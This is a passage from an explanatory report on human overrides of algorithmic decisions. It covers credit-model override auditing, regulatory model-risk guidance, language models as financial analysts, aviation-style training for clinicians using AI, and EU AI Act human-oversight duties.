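If an employer forbids overrides to prevent bad ones, people who have seen the model make mistakes may refuse to use it at all, which is the algorithm aversion that Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015.

In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants with a financial incentive to be accurate chose between their own forecasts and an imperfect model's. They were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held even when the researchers severely restricted the changes they could make.

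The participants did not need to be good at adjusting the model to benefit, because a good forecast made slightly worse can still be better than the one they would have produced alone. In the slider experiment, by contrast, the lenders already used the model, so better results had to come from their adjustments.

Suppose a model recommends a credit limit of $100,000 and the lender may change it by up to 10%. A lender who would have chosen $160,000 without the model can set at most $110,000, so a poor adjustment does little harm. But the lender also can't go below $90,000, even on learning that the customer is about to go out of business. A better policy would allow small changes freely and require a reason and a second person's approval for large ones. Some employers in the slider experiment had rules of this kind, while others required staff to follow the recommendation strictly.

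Forbidding overrides may also lead loan officers to get around the model covertly by changing the information they enter. Slides on the car-loan experiment cite research showing that officers have an incentive to do this to get applications approved. A bank can check an open override more easily than a falsified application.

### How a bank can check its overrides

Banks that use credit scores usually set a cutoff. A low-side override approves an applicant who scores below it, and a high-side override rejects one who scores above it. To find out whether overrides help, a bank has to record each one, including who made it and why, and then track the outcomes.

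Suppose a bank accepts applicants whose predicted chance of default is 5% or less. Its officers approve 200 others, each with a predicted chance of 8%, so the model predicts 16 defaults among them.

| Defaults among the 200 | Rate | What the bank can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | The officers probably knew something the model did not, and the loans met the bank's standard |
| 12 | 6% | The officers may have chosen well among weak applicants, but the loans did not meet the standard |
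| 16 | 8% | The model was right about these applicants, and the overrides only added risk |

Luck alone would produce eight or fewer defaults about one time in fifty. Twelve defaults would be much weaker evidence, and ten overrides by a single officer would provide almost none.

High-side overrides are harder to check because a rejected applicant never gets the chance to repay. The physicians in the drug experiment had a similar problem when they treated nearly everyone the AI had labelled sensitive. A bank can look at how rejected applicants fared with other lenders. It could also approve a small random sample of the applicants its officers wanted to reject, accepting some losses to learn whether they repay.

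The override rate is easy to measure but hard to interpret, as with the radiologists who rejected fewer of an AI's findings over time. A high rate could mean that the model is poor or that officers distrust a good one. A sudden change, or a large difference between officers handling similar applications, is a reason to examine the cases.

If lenders record why they override a model, the bank can learn which kinds of knowledge are useful. Costello and colleagues found that lenders were more likely to have written a comment about a customer when they departed further from the model. One lender wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. Such a promise may be useful information, but the bank needs to compare many similar cases with later payments to find out. A company that wants to learn from its overrides should also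 save the size of each adjustment. Credit2B did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

### The US guidance on model risk

On 17 April 2026, US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis of a model by people with the expertise to find its faults, the independence to be objective and the influence to get changes made. It also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what later happened. If a model's design relies heavily on expert judgment, this comparison helps to assess that judgment too.

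The guidance covers adjustments to a model's output in general terms but does not mention overrides of individual decisions. According to the guidance, good documentation helps a bank track exceptions. A bank can apply the same principles to overrides by having someone outside the lending team review a sample and compare the results with the model's predictions. That person would need the authority to tighten the rules for officers whose overrides do harm, or to have the model corrected if the officers are repeatedly right.

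The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it was withdrawing its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models.

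The new guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. Banks must decide for themselves how to control these systems. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use generative and agentic AI. Until the regulators issue more specific guidance, a loan officer who adjusts a conventional credit score has clearer rules to work within than one who relies on a chatbot's assessment of a borrower.

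### Language models as analysts

The comparison between analysts and AI ended in 2018, before modern language models existed. Newer studies do not yet show clearly whether analysts have kept their advantages.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, tested 13 language models on quarterly reports by US companies from 2001 to 2024. The models forecast the next quarter's earnings per share from management's discussion of the results. The best of them beat the median analyst in only about 40% to 43% of cases. Some may have had the actual results in their training data, which would have inflated their scores. But these were small models that anyone can download, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models available in late 2026.

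The researchers also had the models adjust the analysts' average forecast instead of making their own. The adjusted forecasts were closer to the analysts' than the models' own forecasts had been, but less accurate.

*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) reports a live test in which four chatbots rated the 35 shares in Spain's main index each month from April 2025 to January 2026. The chatbots misinterpreted financial measures, carried errors from one step to the next, and used outdated or invented information. When a person guided and corrected them, they showed some ability to beat the market. The person corrected errors in the working, such as a wrong calculation or an old price, which is easier to do well than adjusting the final rating on a hunch.

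This is limited evidence for human oversight, because ten months is a short test of any investment strategy. The corrections could also continue after the month had begun. The researchers restricted themselves to information from before the cutoff, but someone who has seen how prices are moving may find it hard to ignore that knowledge.

A language model working alone did well in another live test over almost the same period. Chen and Pu (2026), in *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, had it search the web and rate about 1,000 large US companies every trading day. The 20 shares it rated highest each day returned about 50% over nine months, compared with 26% for the index, but its lowest-rated shares did no worse than the market. Chen and Pu suggest that good news is usually consistent across sources, while companies obscure bad news and social media adds noise. The model's difficulty in picking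 out poor performers is similar to the earlier finding that analysts did better on companies in distress, but the test included no analysts, so we cannot tell from it whether people would have identified them.

People's advantage in interpreting public information is therefore doubtful, at least for large companies with heavy analyst coverage. Their advantage from private knowledge is more secure, because a model cannot use a fact that nobody has given it. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) finds that a language model can extract value from analysts' written reports that investors had not fully used, so the analysts' judgment still contributed something. But an analyst or lender with private knowledge can either adjust the model's answer or add the information to the model and let it produce a new one. A bank could test both approaches on the same loans, because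 a lender who has information the model lacks should be consulted but should not necessarily make the final decision.

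## Flight rules for clinical AI: a proposal to borrow aviation's practices

Hospitals that use AI rarely know how well their doctors would do without it, whereas a bank can learn from repayments whether its loan officers improve on a credit model. *Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) argues that hospitals should measure how well doctors do without AI, and should prepare them for AI much as airlines prepare pilots for automation. Seven of the ten authors work in eye medicine and three in Lufthansa's flight safety department. The paper argues from experience in both fields and contains no new data.

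Medicine has already taken surgical checklists and no-blame incident reporting from aviation. Ong and colleagues now want clinicians to treat AI as a "digital copilot", which advises while the clinician stays in command. They make five proposals:

1. Measure how clinicians perform without AI, and consider a minimum amount of unaided practice.
2. Teach trainees basic skills before giving them AI.
3. Agree on the minimum that clinicians must know about AI, including how it fails.
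4. Run simulations in which the AI fails, and take AI away without warning in some places that use it routinely.
5. Teach clinicians how a system works in operational terms, such as which factors raised a patient's risk score.

Earlier trials offer little evidence that the third and fifth proposals protect against wrong advice. Doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course still followed errors planted in a chatbot's advice, and highlighting X-rays barely reduced the harm done by a biased model. Ong and colleagues themselves warn that badly calibrated explanations can create unwarranted trust. The other three proposals are about practice, and the evidence on them is different.

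### Measuring doctors without AI

Ong and colleagues first suggest "manual proficiency quotas" for clinicians. This goes further than aviation, where regulators only recommend hand-flying on ordinary flights and the FAA is wary of quotas. Ong's group would also track how often clinicians agree with the AI, using cases read without it as a baseline for detecting drift in the clinicians or the AI.

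Their model is Britain's diabetic eye screening programme, which regularly tests the people who grade its images. Such testing is practical where there are many similar images with agreed answers. In ordinary work, one doctor often has too few cases for a reliable measurement. If an endoscopist normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients and does 100 colonoscopies a year without AI, the measured rate could by chance be anywhere from about 19% to 37%, which would hide a decline as large as the Polish one. Detecting that decline reliably in one doctor would take roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies before it and 800 after. A radiologist who read 1,000 mammograms without AI would see only about six cancers. Hospitals would therefore need sets of test cases to assess individuals, and could use routine results only for whole departments.

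It is also unclear whether unaided practice preserves skill. The Polish endoscopists did almost half of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI, far more than any likely quota, and their detection rate still fell. If deskilling caused that fall, a quota would not have prevented it. The Japanese doctors, who also worked both with and without AI, did not get worse. Ong and colleagues describe skill decay as predictable and reversible if somebody acts on it, but that lesson comes from aviation, and nobody has yet confirmed it for doctors using AI.

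### Patients seen without the tool

Unaided practice can harm patients if the tool works. In the pooled colonoscopy trials, doctors found adenomas in eight more patients per 100 when they used AI. At that rate, a clinic that did 1,000 colonoscopies a year and switched the AI off for a tenth of them would miss adenomas in about eight more patients a year. Many of these adenomas would be tiny, so the harm is uncertain, but these patients would bear it for the benefit of later ones.

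With still images, a clinic can avoid most of this. The radiologist records a judgment before the software shows the AI's result, as in PRAIM's safety net, so the patient gets both readings. The test is imperfect because a radiologist who knows that the AI will follow may search less carefully. For a similar test, an endoscopist would have to inspect the bowel a second time with AI, which would lengthen the procedure. Testing endoscopists on recorded videos would be cheaper and would put no patient at a disadvantage.

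The unannounced breaks from the AI are harder to defend in live care. Unlike announced tests, they would show what doctors do when they have not prepared, but they would do so on real patients' scans and examinations. A hospital could instead mix old cases with known outcomes into the worklist, unmarked, and withhold the AI's result only for those. Breaks in live care are easier to justify while medical bodies remain undecided about a tool, as the American Gastroenterological Association was about colonoscopy AI in 2025. Once a tool is standard care, patients would reasonably expect a hospital to ask them before withholding it.

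### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Ong and colleagues worry less that younger clinicians will lose their skills ("deskilling") than that they will never acquire them ("never skilling"), a fear Bainbridge also had about a new generation. The glossary of *Flight rules for clinical AI* adds "misskilling", which means learning bad habits from automation, such as a flawed diagnostic shortcut.

Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, explain how the loss could happen. Trainees learn by taking on progressively harder cases under supervision. If an AI keeps supplying the answer, they miss the difficult decisions that would have developed their judgment and their confidence in it. Rachael Bedard, a physician who teaches students and residents, contrasts their position with her own in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training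 worse* (2026). She is confident that she has mastered what doctors do, and uses AI for help with a body of facts that keeps changing. In a survey reported in EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern*, 70% of physicians were somewhat or very concerned about loss of skills among current students and residents.

Ong and colleagues suggest restricting trainees' access to AI in clinical care until they reach basic competence. They cite an experiment in which people learned less deeply from language models than from web search, but this is only indirect evidence about years of medical training. By contrast, endoscopists trained with AI in the small Polish study did at least as well afterwards without it.

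Both results may be right, because the tools do different things. Detection software draws a box around a polyp, which shows the trainee an example of what to look for, but the trainee still has to steer the camera, judge the growth and remove it. A chatbot can supply all the reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. The case for delaying access is therefore stronger for chatbots than for detection software, though a trial that assigned trainees to early or late access would be much better evidence than this argument.

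### Rehearsing AI failure

European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years, according to Ong and colleagues. The closest medical example they give is a drill in which cataract surgeons rehearse what to do if the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation. Hospitals mostly run such drills ad hoc. Ong and colleagues want regular exercises in which the AI fails, followed by a discussion of when the clinicians trusted it and why.

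They cite no trial showing that these exercises help doctors catch AI errors, and the 747 pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings handled the simulated failures no better than the others. A useful exercise would present the system's real errors unannounced, among plenty of correct advice. If the AI fails in every session, doctors may learn to reject it.

The paper does not say who would pay for the practice. At the European pilots' average of 16 hours a year, a department of 50 radiologists would spend 800 hours on it, about half of one full-time post, and instructors and cases would cost extra. Courses are cheap by comparison. RSNA's *Your residents need AI-focused radiology training* lists a foundation certificate at $375 to $405 per person. A screening programme that saves as many readings as MASAI did could use some of that time for practice. Airlines have to provide simulator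 training, but a hospital that bought AI to cut costs has little reason to provide practice unless a regulator or insurer requires it.

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, suggests a less expensive approach in which AI tools periodically test or coach their users instead of only giving answers. His suggestion appears in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

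### Stepping down to a simpler level

One of pilots' "golden rules" is to understand what the automation is doing at all times. A pilot who loses that understanding reduces the level of automation step by step, or turns it off entirely, until the situation is clear again. If an aircraft starts an unexpected descent, for example, the pilot can stop following the stored route and select a heading and altitude directly. If that does not help, the pilot disconnects the autopilot.

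Ong and colleagues see a parallel in anaesthesia, where some systems adjust drug doses automatically and the clinician takes over if the patient's readings drift outside the expected range. They do not work the rule out for scans. Suppose a breast clinic installs a new X-ray machine and the AI then gives its highest risk score to 20 of the next 100 mammograms, when the usual number is seven. The radiologists can see no reason for most of the scores. They could step down like this:

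| Step | Action | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hide the AI's marks and examine the whole image again | The radiologist has already seen the marks |
| 2 | Ask a colleague who has not seen the AI's result to read the scan | Takes a second radiologist's time |
| 3 | Order a further test if the doubt remains | Some healthy women undergo needless tests |
| 4 | Switch the AI off for the whole clinic until somebody finds the cause | Every scan again needs two human readers |

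The rule does not transfer neatly to medicine. An autopilot has a limited number of modes and displays the active one, so a pilot can know what it should do next. A radiologist never understands an image model's score in that way, so applying the rule literally would mean stepping down on every scan. A clinic would need triggers that people can observe, such as new equipment, a patient unlike those the system was designed for, or a sudden change in the share of scans that set off an alarm.

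An unexplained alarm may also be correct. In MASAI, most of the women radiologists recalled from the highest-risk group had cancer. Stepping down should therefore lead to another reader or another test before anyone dismisses the finding.

The simpler level also has to be ready for use. MASAI's procedure needed 44% fewer readings than double reading, so a clinic that had cut its staff to match would face about 79% more readings when it switched the AI off. Its position would be similar to that of the Air France 447 crew, who had to fly in a way they had never practised.

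### Where the comparison with aviation fails

Ong and colleagues call aviation a source of principles, not a blueprint. Aircraft of one type are standardised, while patients vary biologically and make their own decisions about treatment. Aviation has well-funded central bodies that enforce safety rules, whereas health care oversight can be fragmented and underfunded.

They also note that an automatic landing system has certified limits, including a maximum crosswind, and pilots may not use it outside them. Language models have no equivalent limits and can sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. Ong and colleagues leave open whether engineers can build comparable limits into generative AI. Without such limits, doctors cannot follow the pilots' simplest rule, which is to leave the system off in conditions it was not certified for.

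Another objection is that the old skill may no longer be needed. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls fearing that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, he says the technology later improved enough for surgeons to handle many of those complications without open surgery. Wachter, who supports learning from pilots' regular tests, also sees no harm in losing some skills, such as map-reading.

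The surgeons could let the skill decline because they had gained another way to deal with the same complications. For judging whether a mammogram reading is wrong, radiologists' only substitutes so far are a second reader, another AI or a further test. Hospitals could decide which skills to protect by asking what a clinician would have to do if the tool were absent or wrong, and how soon. Timing matters because a doctor can often wait for a colleague, while a pilot has to keep flying the aircraft.

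The evidence from aviation is also less settled than the proposal implies. Flying has become much safer, but that does not show how much of the improvement came from hand-flying practice.

### What medical bodies have adopted

Medical schools and hospitals have begun to act on the teaching proposals. AAMC describes a committee at the University of Missouri that reworked the curriculum around AI, with exercises such as sorting a model's accurate statements from its invented ones. A teacher at George Washington University sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. The US military's medical school, Uniformed Services University (2026), has started a radiology course on AI covering fundamentals, ethics and practical use. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before trainees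 get it.

Radiologists' professional bodies have concentrated on the AI tools. In May 2026 the American College of Radiology and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine issued a joint practice parameter, a guideline for imaging departments. It covers choosing an AI, testing it before use, monitoring its performance and protecting patients' privacy, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports. Departments that follow it can earn a designation from the college, which expects to vote on a formal accreditation programme in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. Monitoring can show that an AI has become less accurate, but a department also needs its doctors to read some images without AI to learn whether they have become less accurate themselves.

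Testing qualified doctors would be a bigger departure from normal practice. Ong and colleagues say that doctors are not regularly benchmarked in routine clinical work after they pass their specialty exams.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will soon require some of the conditions for override. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, a provider must supply such a system in a way that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

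- understand its capacities and limitations, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Hospitals have a matching duty under the European Commission's *Article 26* to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

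Neither duty applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A mammography AI that a private clinic buys in 2027 could stay outside Article 14 until its design changes significantly.

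In December 2025 the Commission proposed removing AI medical devices from most of the Act, but the final law kept them in, as Taylor Wessing explains. The Commission can still limit individual requirements where other EU product law gives equal protection. Equal protection would be hard to argue for Article 14, which requires human oversight, because the EU's medical device regulation has no such requirement, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*.

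Article 14 gives a doctor information and a working control. It does not mention the time a doctor needs to use them or require anyone to check whether the doctor can do better than the AI when the AI is wrong. The duty on automation bias is weaker still because it covers only awareness, which did not protect the doctors in the planted-error trials. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the awareness requirement would be hard to enforce.

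The 2026 amendments also moved away from Ong and colleagues' third proposal. Employers must now support their staff's knowledge of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level.

### Rehearsed shutdowns in trading

RTS 6 already gives trading firms in Europe one equivalent of a flight rule by requiring them to test their shutdown arrangements every year. Such a test can show that the switch works without showing that anyone would use it in time. Knight's staff, for instance, looked for the cause of the problem before shutting the system down.

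A rehearsal closer to a pilot's simulator session would start without warning, in a copy of the trading system, with positions that nobody can immediately explain. The firm would time how long staff took to stop the orders and record whether the person on duty felt entitled to stop them without asking permission. Some sessions should include a burst of legitimate trading, so that the firm also learns how readily its staff stop a system that is working properly.

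Traders need less practice at the automated task itself than pilots or doctors do, because nobody could do a fast algorithm's work by hand. It is more useful for them to rehearse working out what the firm holds after the algorithm is stopped, and reducing those holdings without moving prices further.
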